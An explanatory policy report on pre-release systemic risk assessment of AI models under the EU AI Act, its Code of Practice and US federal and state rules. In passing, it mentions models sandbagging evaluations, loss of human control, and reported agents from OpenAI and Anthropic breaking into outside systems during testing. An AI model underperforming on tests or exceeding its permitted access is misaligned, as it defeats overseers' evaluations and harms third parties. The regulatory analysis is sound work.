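# Systemic risk assessment before AI models are released, and whether it slows domestic AI development

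## What does it mean to assess systemic risk before an AI model is released?

Assessing systemic risk before release means testing whether an advanced AI model could cause large-scale harm, and judging the results, before its developer offers it to the public. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and a few American states have adopted different requirements for such assessments. Supporters want to catch dangerous models while only their developers have them. Opponents expect the requirements to slow AI development in the countries that impose them while rivals elsewhere carry on. Who is right depends a good deal on what the assessment requires and what counts as slowing development.

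### What counts as a systemic risk

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Customers use products built on models. ChatGPT, for example, is a product, and GPT-4 is one of the models that have powered it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many other products. Much of the older literature calls this a foundation model.

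Under the same article, a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is one that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on a model to their customers.

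Ranking models by capability is hard, so EU lawmakers added a threshold based on training computation. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The developer may contest this, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

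A recruitment tool shows how systemic risk differs from the risk of a single product. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance explains that such systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a tool's scores could push down or exclude candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities. Assessors of that tool know who will use it, on whom, and what failure looks like. They can feed it a thousand CVs, change only the gender, and compare the scores. If the tool is bad, it harms people who applied to the employers that bought it.

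The language model underneath a high-risk product may also write software, tutor schoolchildren and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer cannot list all the products that others will build on it. The assessor therefore has to ask what the model can do at all, including for its most malicious user. A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq compares the high-risk product to a supersonic aircraft and the model to a powerful jet engine, which could go into civilian or military machines. Its example is Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, apparently because it is good at understanding and changing code in general. Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners to limit misuse, a risk that a list of intended uses would have missed.

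The word "specific" in the definition is hard to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that if it meant a type of risk found only in the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help a little with cyberattacks or disinformation. They settle, somewhat reluctantly, on treating a risk as systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly more probable or more severe than older models do. An assessor using this test excludes any harm that is just as grave with an older model, however serious it is. They think this exclusion is a mistake, and cite fake sexual images made by image models well behind the frontier. They also note that a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before.

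The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks, fewer than the definition suggests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

### From banks to platforms to models

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking. Economists studying the bank runs of the 1930s wanted a term for how one local failure could set off others, and Hacker and colleagues date its entry into policy to the 1990 Lamfalussy Report on settlement between banks. After the 2008 crisis, the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defined it as the risk that damage to some or all of the financial system will interrupt financial services, with potentially serious harm to the wider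 economy. The guidance considered a bank's size, how easily others could replace its services, and its links with other institutions. It also warned that sharp lines between systemic and non-systemic institutions would miss some threats, and that whether an institution is systemic can change with the state of the economy. The same concern applies to a fixed threshold for AI models, such as 10^25 operations of training compute.

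The European Union applied the term to the internet in its *Digital Services Act* (2022). Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law lists these risks rather than defining them in general terms. The list covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harms such as those to minors and public health. Nineteen platforms and search engines published assessments and audits in late 2024, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that these largely neglected the role of platform design and were vague about data and methods.

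Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and asked suppliers of underlying models only to cooperate with the companies that built on them. The EU governments agreed their position in the Council on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. It still tied obligations to high-risk uses, so a model developer could avoid those obligations by forbidding such uses in its terms. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, calling for developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks in every foundation model, with independent experts involved.

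Tech Policy Press reported that a compromise seemed close by 24 October 2023, with stricter duties for only the most powerful models. It collapsed when Germany, France and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models at a Council working group meeting on 9 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2023) account of the meeting, Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", which Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described as codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe added that developers would have published data sheets on their models, with the results of bias studies.

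Germany, France and Italy argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Aleph Alpha, a German model developer with an interest in the outcome, had made the same argument in lobbying papers described by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that a former French digital minister was leading the lobbying for Mistral, the French developer. But an alliance of small and medium-sized European digital companies wanted rules for the models, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.

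Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It set documentation duties for all general-purpose models, and added evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for those with systemic risk. Kutterer sees a resemblance to the two-level structure of the Digital Services Act. Negotiators chose a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP after discussing values from 10^21 to 10^26. Kutterer also observed that there was no common method for defining systemic risk. The term came from banking, where the danger lies in the connections between institutions, but the law ties it to the capabilities of the model itself.

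### The ladder of duties

Governments can attach very different obligations to the phrase "assess before release". The table runs from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Publish how it tests models and which results would make it hold one back | The developer | Only until the policy is public |
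| Self-assessment | Test its own model and judge the results | The developer | Until its own work is done |
| Filing | Submit the assessment to an authority | The developer, or the authority if the law requires acceptance | Until it submits, or until the authority accepts |
| Mandatory external test | Give an independent evaluator access to the model | The developer, unless the law sets a pass mark | Until the test ends, if the law puts the test before release |
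| Prior approval | Apply to an authority with evidence | The authority | Until the authority says yes |

The name of a requirement doesn't always show how much it would delay a release. In December 2023, Stanford CRFM proposed registering every foundation model in a public EU database through a structured form, with no approval afterwards, to keep the cost low. Such a filing would delay almost nothing. External testing varies as much. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the tiered plan that the three governments refused would have put red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before deployment and the outside audit after it. An audit at that point may uncover a good deal, but it wouldn't delay the release.

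Stricter oversight is not always slower, since a careful self-assessment can take longer than a perfunctory approval. But it gives the developer less control over timing. A developer can speed up its own assessment by hiring more testers, while an applicant for approval has to wait in a queue. The EU's procedure for systemic-risk models relies mainly on self-assessment, with documents going to the Commission.

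### Before release or afterwards?

The oldest reason for acting early is that the harm falls on outsiders. IMF, BIS and FSB staff made this point about banks, which have an incentive to manage their own risk and return but not the effect of their risk-taking on the financial system. A model developer is in a similar position. If criminals use its model to break into a hospital, the developer may lose customers and some reputation, but the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the release, lose much more.

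Courts could in principle correct this by making the developer pay for the damage, though only up to the value of the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has €2 billion in assets and is about to release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected bill is €20 million. A €50 million test that removed the danger would be worth it for society, but the developer would rationally skip it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for small companies with powerful models, yet small companies are the ones lawmakers most like to exempt.

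The case for early action is even stronger for open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or shut the model down. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, remove the safeguards and share it. Checks after release can then lead to penalties, but no court order will bring the copies back.

However, it is hard to know what to look for before release. Kutterer went through the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 and found that most had already turned up in smaller models. The new one appeared when testers chained GPT-4 to other systems and obtained risky results that its own guardrails blocked. Assessors who test a model by itself will tend to miss such risks, and users will find them within weeks. If unexpected risks are the main problem, a regulator gains more from monitoring models in use, with quick incident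 reports, than from a long assessment written before release.

The argument that harm depends on use holds for hiring software, because nobody can tell whether a general language model discriminates against job applicants until somebody builds the tool and chooses the criteria. It is much weaker for offensive cyber capability or help with weapons, where a few malicious users are enough to cause harm and testers can measure the ability without knowing the eventual product. This is a reason to test for a short list of severe dangers before release and leave most other harms to later supervision. It is not enough to justify requiring prior approval, because an authority that cannot foresee the risks any better than the developer adds delay without much knowledge.

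### Three ways to slow a domestic AI industry

When politicians say that a duty will slow AI development at home, they may mean that models will reach customers later. The relevant measure is the release delay, the time between a model being ready and going on sale. Outsiders rarely know when a model was ready, so researchers can instead compare the dates on which a developer launches the same model in different countries. This comparison does not capture the delay if the developer holds up its launch everywhere to satisfy one country's rules.

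The claim that assessment slows research needs separate evidence on how much computation domestic laboratories use for training, how many researchers they employ, and whether their best model is catching up with the best in the world or falling behind. In the EU, the law gives a pre-release duty fairly little scope to slow research directly. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the law excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, meaning first made available in the Union. A company that intends to sell its model will still have to plan its tests while training it. Assessment is more likely to slow research indirectly, if a late launch loses the company revenue that would have paid for the next model.

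The third claim is that founders will start fewer companies, or that existing ones will leave. Researchers could test this by comparing the numbers of new companies, closures and headquarters moves, and the amount of investment, with those in similar countries and in the years before the law. The EU's rules apply to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. A developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco keeps the same duties unless it gives up its European customers, so departures would have to come from something else, such as a wish to be closer to investors or a general sense that Europe is a bad place to build.

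These outcomes can move in opposite directions. If an American developer keeps a new model out of Europe for six months, Europeans get it later, but a European rival may gain an opening. The size of a country's lag is also weak evidence of its cause. In the 2023 dispute, the companies predicted that rules for foundation models would slow Europe's efforts to catch up, but Taylor Wessing, reporting their case, acknowledged that OpenAI, Meta and Google were already far ahead in computing resources, funding, data and talent. They had that lead before the AI Act became law, so only a later change in the lag could be evidence that the Act slowed Europe down.

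## What must a developer do before releasing a model in the European Union?

Before releasing a model with systemic risk in the European Union, a developer must test the model, judge for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve or reply. The legal duties come from five short articles of the AI Act. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign.

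### The five articles

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which Article 51 presumes systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their largest training runs well in advance, so the notice will often be due before training has finished. A developer can contest the presumption in the notice, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

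Article 53 covers every general-purpose model, whether or not it poses systemic risk. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

Article 55 sets out the pre-release duties: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these duties are vague. A developer cannot tell from Article 55 how many tests to run or what result should stop a release.

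Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise to assess each model fully before it goes on the market, run lighter tests during training, and monitor the model after release. Independent experts drafted the chapter for the Commission, and its text is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### The developer writes its own rules first

Signatories first write a Safety and Security Framework, a company rulebook for judging risk. In it, they describe when they will test models during training, what results would make a risk unacceptable, and which safeguards they would add as a model becomes more dangerous. They must also forecast when they will build a model more dangerous than any they have now, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence their release decisions.

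The Safety and Security chapter requires the developer to confirm the Framework, which means getting it through the company's own approval process, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

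The most important part of the Framework is its risk tiers, which are levels of capability that the developer can measure. At least one tier must lie above anything the model can currently do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sets a tier at solving 60% of a set of realistic hacking tasks, and its new model solves 52%. The model is below the tier, but the developer must also apply a safety margin, because its testers may not have got the best performance out of the model, later updates may improve it, and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the developer thinks that better tools could add ten percentage points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

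The company itself sets the 60% figure. CSET argues that the system still restrains developers, because they must set their criteria in advance and can't loosen them when a launch is close. I trust this restraint less than CSET does.

The same chapter lets a developer update its Framework whenever appropriate, with a version number and a note of what changed, so a company could move the tier to 70% shortly before a release if it gave a reason. The AI Office would learn of the change within five business days of its confirmation, possibly after the model was already on sale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving developers so much discretion could weaken the limits on what they build.

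### Finding the risks and measuring them

Every signatory must assess the Code's four specified risks, which are described in the chapter's appendices. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Manipulation counts if it targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. The weapons and cyberattack risks concern models that make an attack much easier to carry out or much more damaging.

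The developer must then look for further systemic risks in all the areas that the Act's definition covers. Examples include major accidents, damage to privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The word "specific" in the definition excludes many of these risks, which makes the task smaller.

For each risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber scenario, a small criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write code to exploit it and lock the hospital out of its records. The developer can then consider which of these steps the model makes easier and design tests for them. It must also gather evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as research papers, records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts.

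The tests can be question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, or uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of noticing unexpected abilities.

Appendix 3 requires test results to be accurate, reproducible, and applicable outside the laboratory. Testers must also make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the criminals in the scenario. They must guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it is being tested. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, and a developer can test several risks at once.

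The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It may express the estimate as a numerical range or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies with the same evidence could reasonably choose different labels, and the chapter provides no common scale for deciding which is right.

### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One applies when a developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then treat the lack of an outside check as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is understandable because few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons risks, but it means that a shortage of evaluators alone does not stop a release.

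The other exception is for what the chapter calls "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares its new model with a reference model on the market, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different harm scenario, scores no more than slightly higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capability, and has no other known feature that would materially raise the risk. The developer then needs no external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every specified and identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

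A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have reached the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know the model in detail, which in practice mostly means using one of its own, and have no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. A model from early 2025 can therefore serve as the safe standard even if nobody assessed it under these rules. This shortcut does little for a company pushing the frontier, because its new model will almost by definition score higher than its old ones. It mainly helps developers that release smaller or cheaper versions of their existing models.

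If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another one or do the full assessment.

### Deciding, and reporting the decision

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then identify, analyze and judge its risks again. Possible safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first.

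Developers must also protect the model's weights from theft by, at least, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A model that is weaker than some open-weight model is exempt, because a thief could download the better one.

The developer justifies its decision in a Model Report. It must say why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any reports from external evaluators, and an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. An official can read the sample inputs and outputs to see whether the model was failing at the task or the test was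 broken.

The developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided that it promptly files an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any information about major changes in the risk landscape.

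The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET regards this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

Smaller companies may include less detail in the Model Report, ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, and have one board member oversee risk where a large company would need a committee. They must still do the tests, and they may not release a model with unacceptable risks.

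### An example with dates

Larkspur is an invented company about to release its first model above the threshold. In September 2027 its engineers extend a training run and realise it will pass 10^25 FLOP.

| Date in 2027 | What Larkspur does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Learns that the model will cross the threshold; opens a call for external evaluators | The two weeks for notification begin |
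| 20 September | Notifies the Commission | Last day under Article 52 |
| 1 October | Finishes training; closes the call after 20 business days | The Code's example of an early search |
| 4 October | Begins testing, with one external evaluator | Testing lasts 20 business days, to 29 October |
| 18 October | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification |
| 25 October | Gives the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
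| 1 November | Adds safeguards after a worrying cyber result, and tests again for two weeks | Measure 4.2 |
| 15 November | Decides that the risks are now acceptable | The developer's own decision |
| 16 November | Releases the model and files an interim report | The Framework is more than two weeks old |
| 7 December | Files the full Model Report | 15 business days after release |

Larkspur never waits for an answer from regulators in Brussels. The closest thing to a waiting period is the two weeks between confirming the Framework and releasing the model, which overlap with testing. This period will not apply to Larkspur's next model because the company will already have a Framework. Six weeks of testing and repairs delayed the release, but a careful company would have done some of that work anyway.

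The deadlines also have a weakness. They allowed Larkspur to confirm its Framework two weeks after testing began, when early results were probably already in. A company could therefore look at its scores first and then set risk tiers that suit them.

### What the Code binds, and whom

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. Signing doesn't imply that a company has a dangerous model, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to only a small number of developers.

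The Commission offers signatories to the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET calls the benefit a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Commission says, more cautiously, that signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code.

A developer that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it meets Article 55. Meta, which has not signed, still has to evaluate its systemic-risk models, reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the weights. But the Framework deadlines and the Model Report come only from the Code, so Meta does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report on release day. It has to have the evidence ready if the Commission asks. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth regulators will look for in such cases, which would make it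 hard for a non-signatory to satisfy them with much less.

### Five developers or hundreds of models

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover more than just the most advanced models. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years.

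The first figure counts companies and the second counts models. One company can easily release ten models, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. As computing gets cheaper, a firm well behind the frontier will be able to afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the law will presume that this model is among the most capable in the world. The firm would then have duties written with OpenAI and Google in mind.

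The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, consider measures other than computation, and announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. If the Commission does this, the heavy duties will stay with companies, most of which already have large safety teams. Otherwise, the "similarly safe or safer" shortcut will lighten newcomers' duties only if they have a reference model they know in detail, and many won't.

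### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it can now demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million. A Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models and was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

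The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The Mondaq commentary gives 29 August, a Saturday. That may be the date of the announcement instead, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

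The AI Office asked one group of developers about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their missing summaries of training data. The Commission did not name any of the companies.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing that summer. Citing the same report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Her outlet had not verified the report. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, said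 formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office had only 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The law did not create an approval system for frontier models, and an office of this size would struggle to run one.

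The EU also depends on others for access to models. It waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again.

### Models that never leave the company

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on an unsettled point of law, because the break-ins happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore use a powerful unreleased model for months, perhaps to help build the next one, before the Act required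 any assessment.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complain that the rules leave Europeans unprotected during this phase. Huijts, a competition lawyer, likewise concludes that internal research models and testing before release are generally out of scope. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman told journalists that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Another official specified, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply once a model escapes and has an impact in the EU.

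This argument may fail in court. Placing on the market ordinarily means offering a product to customers, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been offered to anyone. The Commission has a better case if the agent ran on a model that was already for sale in the EU, since the duties for such a model continue after release. But even if a court accepts the Commission's broad reading, the duty would arise only once the model had escaped, so the developer could be fined but would not have had to assess the model beforehand.

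As written, the Code goes further than the Act. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing and using it only if the risks are acceptable. The glossary expressly includes use by the developer itself. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so a signatory could argue that its promises do not apply to models the Act does not cover.

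Requiring an assessment before internal use would make the rules more useful against loss of control, where the danger may come before release. It would also be the first EU duty to directly hinder research on unreleased models, which developers can currently experiment with as much as they like.

### Specialised biology models

The law may also fail to cover dangerous models on the market if they are too specialised to count as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version is open-weight, while the developer offers the larger ones only through an interface with safety filters.

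Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They did not test this in a laboratory, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger, partly because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill.

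Their legal argument is stronger. A model must be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk under the Act, and the Act does not settle whether performing a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. Recital 98 favours including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines favour excluding it, because their criteria are more than 10^23 FLOP of training and an ability to generate language, and they exclude models built for narrow purposes such as chess or the weather. ESM3 works with proteins and does not take human language as input.

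ESM3's training also used only about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines to match. They would also consider amending the Act so that a model could be classified as having systemic risk without being general-purpose, though that would take much longer.

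The Commission could act on the first proposal without new legislation, but it would have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a protein-design model is awkward to compare with a chatbot. Designation would also come too late for the smallest version, whose weights anyone could already have downloaded.

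## How far does the United States go in checking models before release?

No American law requires a developer to let anyone else check a model before release. California makes the largest developers publish their own safety assessments, and New York will follow in January 2027. Federal agencies test models only if the developer agrees. In June 2026, the federal government used export law to cut off two Anthropic models three days after their launch, the closest it has come to banning a model.

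### What the states require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and how they respond to the results. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if the model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment for each new model by the day they release it, and state how much external evaluators were involved.

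California's SB 53 doesn't require any state official to read a developer's safety documents before a model is released. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own safety framework. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and a negligible share for Google. If a company already tests its models, SB 53 probably delays release by no more than the time it takes to do some paperwork. The law goes further than the EU's AI Act in one respect, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

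New York came closer to banning the release of dangerous models. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act largely copies California's approach and appears to drop the ban. It still requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

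Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California has no such requirement. An annual audit can check whether a company followed its own procedures over the past year, but it is a poor way to catch a dangerous model before launch, because a developer may release several models between audits. Connecticut has adopted only internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

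The White House has tried to discourage such laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers above the same 10^26 threshold, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the administration wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate. In December 2025, President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

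### Federal testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In the first agreements with its parent agency, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the tests. On 5 May 2026 the center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

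CAISI's testers concentrate on national security: cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. They have no power to stop a release. If they find something alarming, they can tell the developer and the rest of the government, and the developer decides what to do.

The US center for AI safety gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally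 to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding.

### The drug-approval idea and the June order

Previews of Anthropic's Mythos and its hacking ability led the administration to consider stronger checks. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration might create a working group of officials and industry executives to design a federal review of new models. White House National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett compared the idea with the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the comparison implies that AI models would need federal approval before release.

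The reported plan was weaker than his comparison suggested, because a bad result would not necessarily have blocked a release. Intelligence and cybersecurity officials would have overseen the review. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a group designed with the companies under review would lack independence. She noted that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the laboratories. She proposed funding a network of independent institutes that would have their own computers, test models before and after release, and publish the results.

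A practical difficulty with her argument is that if most of the expertise is inside the companies, a body that excludes them will start out knowing less than the people it checks. That is a reason to pay for independent testers early, but it doesn't justify letting the companies help choose the rules.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that rejected the approval system used for drugs and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share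 it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, noting that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also addresses only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

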